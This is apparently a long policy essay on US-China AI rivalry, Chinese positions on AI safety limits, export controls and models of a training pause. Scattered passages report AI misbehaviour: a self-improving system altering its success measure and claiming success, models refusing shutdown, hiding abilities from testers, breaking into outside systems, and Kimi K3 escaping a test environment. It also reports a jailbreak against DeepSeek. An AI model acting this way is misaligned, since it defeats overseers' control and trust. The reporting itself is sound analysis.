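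Lu Chuanying, a political scientist at Tongji University, compared American and Chinese approaches to AI in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (roughly "The Development, Application and Governance of AI in China and the United States"), a 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He described an American "model-centred road", which concentrates resources on ever more capable models and uses export controls to keep rivals a generation behind. China, in his account, spreads AI through its economy as a kind of infrastructure. He called both approaches rational, and thought the American one offered faster breakthroughs but risked locking the country into a single technology.

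Much of the harsher reading came later and was about Anthropic. On August 30, 2026, the state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian (2026) asked how a company "convinced that it was saving humanity" had become known for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. It cited a warning from China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code could send users' location and identity data abroad without their consent.

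These writers' views are not typical of what Chinese readers see. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays, including Aschenbrenner's. It classed 85% of them as neutral, and only 43% mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes these omissions mostly to self-censorship and to readers' greater interest in technology. Many Chinese readers have therefore read the American warnings about AI without the passages that would make them doubt the motive.

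### Whether China must race

The expert in the Global Times concluded that other countries should make technology a strategic priority. This is a reasonable response to a rival that announces a race, whatever the rival thinks about safety. But China had already done so by 2017, when its government adopted the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to seize the initiative.

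It is less clear that China is running the race that Americans describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main plan for using AI in its economy does not mention AGI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. The article also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

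If Beijing now started such a project in response to the American one, the people who had warned of it would have helped cause it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique by a writer worried about existential risk, makes this objection to *Situational Awareness*, arguing that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world in the essay more likely.

A country that fears losing can also try to stop the leader. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that an American drive to dominate AGI could lead China to retaliate with cyberattacks, according to *Eric Schmidt Warns Against a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI* (2025).

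Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks reasoned that a state that built superintelligence could dominate all others if it kept sole control, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Either prospect would give rivals grounds to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hoped that the fear of sabotage would keep every state from seeking a monopoly.

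This is a serious objection to the commission's plan, because the more openly Washington pursues dominance, the more reason Beijing has to interfere. The deterrent looks less reliable than the nuclear one because each side would have to know what the other was training, and researchers at Fudan doubted that outsiders could tell. A government might also attack a harmless project by mistake, or notice a dangerous one too late.

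### Whether safety talk is a cover

People in Washington have cited competition with China to oppose AI safety rules more often than they have cited safety to justify holding China back. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's AI order on similar grounds. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Many of the keenest advocates of American dominance play down the dangers of AI, although one would expect them to stress those dangers if Americans had invented them to hold China back.

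Some advocates of American AI dominance also have a commercial interest in it. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, was also an adviser at Palantir, which sells AI to the American military. Scale AI and Palantir both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. Chinese critics could therefore question the motives behind American warnings about China as well as those about AI safety.

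Some Americans do want the United States to lead in AI and also worry about the risks. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to gain time for safety work, and Anthropic wants one partly for the same reason. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", about six weeks before he co-wrote the warning against a Manhattan Project. Wanting to win a race is consistent with fearing a particular way of running it.

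The danger can be real even if those who warn of it have mixed motives. Yuyuantantian assumes in its question that Anthropic believes in its mission, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company's safety talk is only a cover. However, a sincere company can still seek too much power.

### What the proposers gave up

The sacrifices a proposer makes are better evidence of its motive than the essays it publishes. A proposer that sincerely wants a limit should accept it even when that puts it at a disadvantage, whereas one that wants an advantage will favour limits that fall on others.

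| Conduct | Cost to the proposer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that buys into chips, energy and data centres | None, if the race goes on | He believes his forecast, and gains if others believe it too |
| Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models worldwide in September 2025 | Sales to those companies | It sincerely wants to deny China advanced AI |
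| Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands in early 2026 | Billions of dollars in revenue, by its own estimate | It will defy Washington over some principles |
| Anthropic asked for chip controls, action on distillation and export promotion in May 2026 | Little | It wants to keep the lead |
| Anthropic offered to join a verified pause in June 2026 | Potentially very large, but only if others joined | Nobody has tested it |

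Anthropic's September 2025 ban is a sacrifice that is easy to misread. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) said that the company had put national security ahead of near-term profit. Tarun Chhabra heads Anthropic's national security work and earlier helped create the chip controls in the Biden White House. He gave no figure for the lost sales. The ban also served the company's longer-term interest by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models. It is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, but almost no evidence of whether the company would accept a limit on itself.

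A better test would be whether a proposer would still want the limit if it let China catch up. Anthropic has come close to saying it would not. Its May paper presents near-parity as the bad scenario, and Amodei's September essay made keeping the lead a condition of slowing down. The third premise is therefore true of Anthropic's chip policy, by the company's own account. This doesn't show that the premise is true of the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter would have let Chinese developers catch up to GPT-4.

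Chhabra's testimony also suggests that the company wanted a large and lasting inequality. He wanted America to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the scientific, technological and manufacturing fields that AI could transform. He wrote that the main question about China's weakness in chips was how to preserve it for as long as possible. He stressed that his concern was authoritarian government, not the Chinese people. But List accused England of protecting the same kind of lasting lead in manufacturing, and a Chinese factory owner would lose by America's lead whatever the reason for it.

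### Anthropic's case for a lead, and Ding's reply

Anthropic argues that an American lead is safer than a close race. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, it says, companies in both countries will hurry to release models, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company also considers Chinese developers less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

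These figures support a real concern about Chinese models. But in Anthropic's good scenario, where every laboratory at the frontier is American, a two-year lead over China would not stop laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic from rushing to beat each other. The lead would improve safety only if they agreed to use it for that, or if Washington made them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, published the most detailed criticism of the paper. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter from about two weeks later, he picked out seven assumptions that he thought Anthropic had not defended:

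1. The next two years will decide the competition.
2. Armies and economies will adopt new AI capabilities almost at once.
3. China will be better at adopting AI if its models are nearly as good.
4. The world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI.
5. The Chinese state would have had first use of a hacking model like Mythos if a Chinese laboratory had built it.
6. Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models.
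7. A close race makes developers less responsible.

Ding's strongest argument is about adoption. He found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and that electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, so it is doubtful that China would race ahead even if its models were equally good. He also notes that the American company Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model, so the two countries' AI industries are less separate than Anthropic's scenarios imply.

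Ding is less convincing on timing. He accuses Amodei of moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026 to 2028, but Anthropic wrote that it expected such AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2026. His long view also assumes that AI will spread like electricity. He grants that self-improving AI could be different, and the events of the summer of 2026 made that possibility harder to dismiss.

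Ding disputes Anthropic's claim about close races by quoting a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams compete to build powerful AI. In the paper, adding a team increases the danger under some conditions and reduces it under others. This result weakens Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it, because it concerns the number of teams and not the size of the leader's advantage.

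### Whether Washington can be a partner

Ding makes his most important point for China in a footnote. He writes that if Anthropic really wants China to cooperate on safety, tighter chip controls will get in the way, especially if the two countries later need devices on the chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should admit the tradeoff. The company takes the opposite view, that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. It also wrote that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. This gives Chinese negotiators a clear reason to wait until the gap has narrowed.

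Even so, few Chinese specialists have concluded that the United States is an unfit partner. Xiao Qian wrote in the CISS collection that the story of winning the AI race now dominated American policy, but still argued for joint work on safety testing and a channel for reporting serious incidents. In the English version, Xiao warned that zero-sum thinking makes cooperation "politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary". Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, noted that both Democratic and Republican administrations had kept talking to China about AI. In November 2024, the same month that the commission called for its Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

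Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more reserved. She told Guancha.cn that Americans no longer argue about whether to compete with China, only about how to do it and how much to sacrifice for it. She favoured cooperation on safety tests, warnings of accidents and preventing military miscalculation, but did not expect any soon on core model capabilities, training data or advanced chips, which are the subjects a capability freeze would cover. Her position is sensible for a country that takes the American plans literally, because an incident hotline is useful even to rivals who both want to win.

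A freeze could work without goodwill if each side could verify the other's compliance. The American Joint Chiefs wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in 1963, but the partial test ban held, partly because atmospheric nuclear explosions are easy to detect. AI training is much easier to hide, so the other side's intentions matter more.

American talk of dominance also affects the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

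## Chinese support for AI limits and the conditions attached

Chinese advocates of AI safety rules include some of the country's best-connected scientists and a former vice foreign minister, and several have warned of human extinction. The table covers five of them and draws on two accounts. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the group for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* is a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

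| Expert | Position | View | Appeals that Carnegie or MIRI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of a Beijing AI safety institute | Nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe | Signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University; China's only Turing Award winner | "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" | A main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety |
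| Xue Lan | Tsinghua; adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council | Existing agreements on AI are fragmented and too weak | Signed two of the dialogues' first three statements |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua; former vice foreign minister | The great powers should work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry | None |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua | China and the United States should rebuild trust to deal with existential risks | None |

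Of these appeals, only the pause letter called for anyone to stop. The extinction statement, which the US-based Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the dialogues called for coordinated action against "uncontrolled frontier AI development". Yao and Xue also co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng is therefore the only one of the five whose signature clearly supports a freeze. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition, so signing it would be a comparable commitment. But Carnegie's study came out four months before the statement and MIRI's memo does not cover it, so neither shows whether any of the five signed.

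Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. If he is right, it doesn't matter which country builds superintelligence first, and China would lose nothing by agreeing with the United States not to build it.

Xiao accepts the danger but distrusts the person warning of it, and accused Amodei of defending his company's lead. Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that talk of an AI doomsday was exaggerated and that AI was still a tool. But in his own experiments on self-improving AI, the system sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported that it had succeeded. His team is trying to make such systems safe rather than slow them down.

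### The safety framework of September 2026

On September 14, 2026, the day Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third annual edition of a guide to AI risks. The committee wrote it with state institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice.

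The preface says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether this will outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. Anthropic had described the same danger in June, and Fudan's researchers responded then by citing Western skeptics.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts that the first edition treated loss of control as a possibility, saying it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The third edition cites industry reports that models have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, and broken into real outside systems to improve a test score.

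The framework has a separate section on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An agent may use permissions it should not have, misinterpret its instructions, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. On cyber risk, the framework warns that attackers can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent with a legitimate task may, without being told to, attack a system that blocks its progress.

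It adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities, which is a worry for a country that is behind. On September 13 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. But fear of a rival's models can lead a country to build similar ones as easily as to want limits.

The same document contains the complaint about American controls. It lists among the risks to AI safety certain countries' use of "technological monopoly and export controls" (技术垄断和出口管制) to create barriers to development and cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese regulators evidently see no conflict between fearing self-improving AI and resenting the United States, the leader in AI.

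The framework does not have the force of law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance that regulators can still use as a standard for judging companies (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026, the text of a state television programme). The framework's guiding principles make innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and promise companies room for trial and error. They also call for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risks.

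In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials from bodies that helped draft the framework said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's technical centre, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. An American negotiator would therefore hear the danger described in much the same way in Beijing, but the framework's preface and principles do not propose slowing AI development.

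### What Chinese supporters want in return

Four conditions recur in Chinese statements that favour international rules. They appear in the framework, in officials' speeches, and in a paper presented in Paris in February 2025 by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the body Carnegie studied.

| Condition | How Chinese texts put it | Could a treaty text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
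| Equal participation | All countries should take part in discussing the rules | Largely, by giving members equal votes and a share in the drafting |
| A right to development | Innovation comes first, and leading countries should help others build capacity | In part, because the right will conflict with any limit low enough to bind China |
| A UN role | The UN should be the central platform for consultation | Yes |
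| No technology blockade | Export controls are barriers to development | Only on paper, until Washington changes its own rules and licences |

China's conduct suggests the UN role is the most negotiable of these conditions. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 at a British summit outside the UN, and in 2026 it agreed to talks with Washington alone. The new framework's principle on international cooperation names Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization and does not mention the UN. Chinese diplomats may care more about avoiding a group that the United States controls than about the UN itself.

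Equal participation could mean one vote for each country, which would give China the same formal weight as Kenya, or a bargain between the two leading AI powers, which would give China the same weight as the United States but exclude Kenya. Chinese officials publicly ask for one vote for each country, though a two-power bargain would serve China better in talks about frontier models. Such a bargain resembles the arrangement between the superpowers that China denounced in the 1960s.

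A right to development can mean access to useful technology, which is compatible with a cap on the most dangerous models. It can also mean freedom to build anything the leader has built. Under the second meaning, any freeze would violate the right, and so would a common ceiling below the American level unless the Americans gave up their existing models.

The condition on technology blockades is the hardest to meet. A treaty can oblige its members to trade, but officials can still delay a licence or find a security reason to refuse one. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for peaceful nuclear exchange, yet suppliers still decide what to sell. It is unclear whether Beijing would insist on this condition before accepting any limit. If it did, its support for limits would depend on a concession that the last two American administrations have refused.

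### How far the experts reach decision-makers

CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China in international discussions. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua, and in mid-2025 it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own and did not test models. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did test them.

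CnAISDA's name puts safety before development in English and development before safety in Chinese. The two versions of its Paris paper differ in a similar way. In the English version, CnAISDA wants scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could endanger humanity. In the Chinese version, it asks only for early warning (进行预警), without mentioning the thresholds that any enforceable limit would need.

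The experts have access to policymakers. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai in July 2026, and so does the new framework. In April 2025 a Politburo study session called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Xi and the framework have since repeated that call. It is hard to tell from shared phrases who persuaded whom, and Chinese officials routinely repeat approved ones. But the experts' concerns have clearly become acceptable to China's top leaders.

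They have had less effect on what companies must do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments, but Singer and colleagues concluded that the safety group was still a minority in a policy community focused on growth. The researchers thought the government supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in international talks.

CnAISDA may be losing even that role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the framework, predicted that the new China-led world organization would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. The 2026 edition mentions that organization, which fits the prediction. If the prediction is right, foreign governments will probably deal more with Chinese diplomats and less with the scientists who worry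 most about AI risks.

### Sceptical and hopeful readings

Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reports that people in China regard the fear of losing control as a purely American problem, while the country concentrates on taking the lead. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics of talks with Beijing believe China will use the talks as a cover for complaining about export controls. China sent a delegation led by foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, to the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024.

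MIRI interprets China's statements more hopefully. Its memo quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. It also quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Both can be right, since Wagner was talking about the dangers of AI and Su about the terms of a pause.

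Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. MIRI collected encouraging statements, but the official ones call for control, coordination and emergency plans and do not offer to slow anything down. Lin's account may describe companies well, but it does not describe the regulators, who have written about loss of control in three successive frameworks. Even the Global Times has published both views. A day after its editorial on Amodei's "Cold War playbook", it ran *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which quoted experts who blamed Washington for the confrontation but also argued that no winner could escape the risks of AI.

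Beijing's actions would be better evidence of its support for AI limits than its statements. In August, British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of their test environment, so the danger no longer comes only from American models. If Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model for safety reasons while American companies went ahead, the sceptics would have to reconsider.

### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

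In 2026 China also began to consider restricting access to its own technology. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. By October 29 Wagner and Lindblad were referring to "new AI export controls" in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, though they did not expect the controls to end the release of open-weight models.

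Whether such controls would kick away the ladder depends on what they cover. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, which nobody can recall, and lose only later versions. A narrow rule against releasing models with dangerous hacking skills would serve a safety purpose that the new framework supports. CnAISDA's Paris paper had already called for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is hard to combine with open release. Fu has defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily, but conceded that they may be easier to misuse.

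A broad rule keeping China's best models from foreigners would be much harder to defend. In September China's commerce ministry had objected to American companies' geographic restrictions, and Mao Ning had spoken of building ladders for the Global South. With such a rule, Beijing would be accepting that national security can justify unequal access, and its quarrel with Washington would be about which restrictions are justified. Beijing could answer that it was only responding to American controls, but the United States has strong models of its own, so the loss would fall mainly on countries that have none and rely on Chinese ones. Those countries could repeat to Beijing what Guo told Washington in January 2025 about depriving developing countries of the right to make their own progress.

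## Would a global pause preserve or shrink the American lead?

Some Chinese critics, such as the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, say that Americans want a pause to keep their lead, while many American critics say that a pause would give the lead away. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how the pause works and on whether the lead in question is in models, where American companies are only months ahead, or in chips, where they are years ahead.

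### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from 4 to 14 months. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), gave a similar figure of six to nine months.

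Other estimates of the gap are shorter. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares open and closed models rather than countries, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Graylin's paper for the Asia Society, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from 12 to 14 months. He gives no source for these figures, and some of his other evidence concerns popularity rather than capability. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. By his account they also cost about a tenth as much, which may explain why people used them.

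The smallest figure is the 2.7% gap in scores that Fudan's researchers cited, which Caixin Global (2026) also reported from Stanford University's AI Index. A gap in scores does not translate directly into months, because scores rise slowly when a test is nearly solved or when users can hardly tell two good answers apart. In those cases, a small gap can represent a long delay.

The apparent size of the American lead also depends on who picks the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 in July. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 was therefore behind the best American model even on tests Moonshot chose, but a reader could use the same results to argue that China had caught up.

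Epoch's seven-month estimate is the most reliable of these, because it comes from one method applied over several years. But it is an average, and more recent evidence suggests a lag nearer four months. All the estimates compare released models, so they don't account for unreleased ones.

### The gap in chips

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, while Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese site citing Epoch's data, China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. The American share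 of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave a much smaller gap. He told a conference in September that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures appear to cover all computing, including ordinary servers, which are of little use for training a frontier model.

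None of these totals shows how much compute each country could put into one model. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, that capacity is counted as Malaysia's. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute is used for something other than frontier models. Company budgets are a closer guide, and they show a wide gap too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

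Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to study Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and the chips inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They searched for other Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

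China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each performing about a seventh as well as Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep its suppliers from getting the best chipmaking machines. Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the advanced memory that China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

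The gap also depends on how many chips the United States lets China buy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. A training pause that kept the export controls would therefore preserve China's main disadvantage, its limited computing power.

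### A seven-month lead under two kinds of pause

The design of a pause affects the lead in models. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, meaning the follower can build today what the leader could build seven months ago. Under a verified standstill, the gap stays at seven months until the pause ends.

Under a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the leader stops and the follower keeps climbing. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. It also learns from the leader, by reading its papers, hiring its engineers or distilling its models, and this closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, d. The gap then changes at the rate

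dg/dt = −(a + d·g)

Let a be 0.5 and d be 1/14. The follower starts by gaining 0.5 + 7/14 = 1 month of progress per month, which is the speed at which it had been keeping pace with the leader. The solution is

g(t) = 14·e^(−t/14) − 7

The gap shrinks to 4.3 months after three months and 2.1 months after six. It reaches zero after 14·ln 2, or about 9.7 months, when e^(−t/14) equals one half. The follower needs more than seven months because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. By the end, it relies on its own research alone and moves at half its original speed.

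The formula comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a study of AI pauses by an economist at Texas A&M University. A follower whose own research had supplied all its progress would catch up in seven months, while one whose research had supplied only a tenth would need nearly 18. If the leader blocked all copying on the day the pause began, a follower that owed half its progress to its own research (a = 0.5) would need 14 months.

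Nobody has measured a or d for Chinese companies, but the two governments' positions on distillation imply different values. American officials say Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models. If so, d is high and a is low, and a halted American company would stay ahead for a long time. That weakens the American objection that a pause would let China catch up. China's commerce ministry stresses its companies' own innovation, which would mean they could catch up sooner. That weakens the Chinese objection that a pause would lock in the American lead.

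### Ten training runs to one

An agreement that set the same limit on the size of each training run for both sides would still favor the side with more chips. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower, and the follower has enough for one run of the maximum size at a time. The leader can do ten. It can try ten methods and keep the best, or do a single run and use the other chips for experiments, safety research and paying customers.

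Extra experiments yield less and less, so a leader with ten times the chips would be less than ten times as fast. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, which would make the leader a little over three times as fast. The follower could still end up researching at about a third of the leader's speed under the same legal limit.

Chips would also pile up during a pause that restricted only training. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measured the growth of the world's total since 2022. Growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since a surge in 2023. A pause might reduce demand further, although companies would still need chips to serve their customers.

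Suppose both sides' chip stocks double every seven months, and a forbidden training run, large enough to go beyond the frozen frontier, needs as much computing as the follower's original chips could do in a year. The table shows how long such a run would take each side with the chips it has at the time.

| Months into the pause | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Leader's forbidden run | Follower's forbidden run |
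|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| 7 | 20 | 2 | 0.6 months | 6 months |
| 14 | 40 | 4 | 0.3 months | 3 months |

The ratio stays at ten to one, but both sides can break out of the agreement faster, and each has less time to notice that the other is doing it. After 14 months, the leader would need only about nine days to break out. On these figures, China has more reason to worry about secret American training than the United States has to worry about secret Chinese training, although the latter is American politicians' main concern.

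An agreement could also freeze the number of chips, which would stop the warning times from shrinking. But that would fix the ratio at ten to one, and China's commerce ministry said in September that the United States wanted a monopoly on computing power. The charge of kicking away the ladder therefore best fits the measure that would do most to make a pause safe for both sides.

### What a cap of 10^26 would stop

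A real agreement would need a numerical limit, and an obvious candidate is 10^26 operations, the level at which American companies briefly had to report their training runs. A cap there would stop very little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which a cap on computing would not restrict.

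Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 models show a similar pattern. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were above the cap, at about 3.5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably below it, at 6.6 × 10^25. The Chinese models were much further below. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was at 1.5 × 10^25, and DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were at about 4 × 10^24. Moonshot could have used more than twenty times as much computing before reaching the cap.

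Hardly anyone would therefore reach a cap of 10^26. The cap would neither lock in nor end the American lead, since companies on both sides could keep improving their models below it. The side with better algorithms and more chips for experiments would probably improve its models faster.

A cap of 10^25, by contrast, would have ruled out GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only Qwen3-Max among the Chinese models just mentioned. Chinese companies have had to manage with less computing, so a low cap would deprive Americans of computing that most Chinese developers already lack. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index, with less than a hundredth of the estimated computing.

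That comparison is too favorable to Kimi, because Moonshot worked later and could learn from larger models that nobody could have built under the cap. Epoch also describes its estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. But an equal cap low enough to matter would probably shrink the American lead, and a Chinese negotiator who rejected every compute threshold as containment might be turning down a good offer.

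### How long a standstill could hold

Gan mainly asks how long two rivals could maintain a pause when either might cheat. Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models' capabilities but continue safety research. Each prefers joint restraint to a race, but would gain most by advancing alone while the other waits. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. The lag and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are based on judgment rather than measurement.

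From these assumptions Gan derives five propositions:

1. *Catching up.* A follower needs longer than its lag to catch a halted leader, as in the invented example.
2. *Overtaking.* A leader that slows down keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.
3. *Response.* A government that discovers cheating will restart its own programme only if the position it would recover is worth the extra cost and danger.
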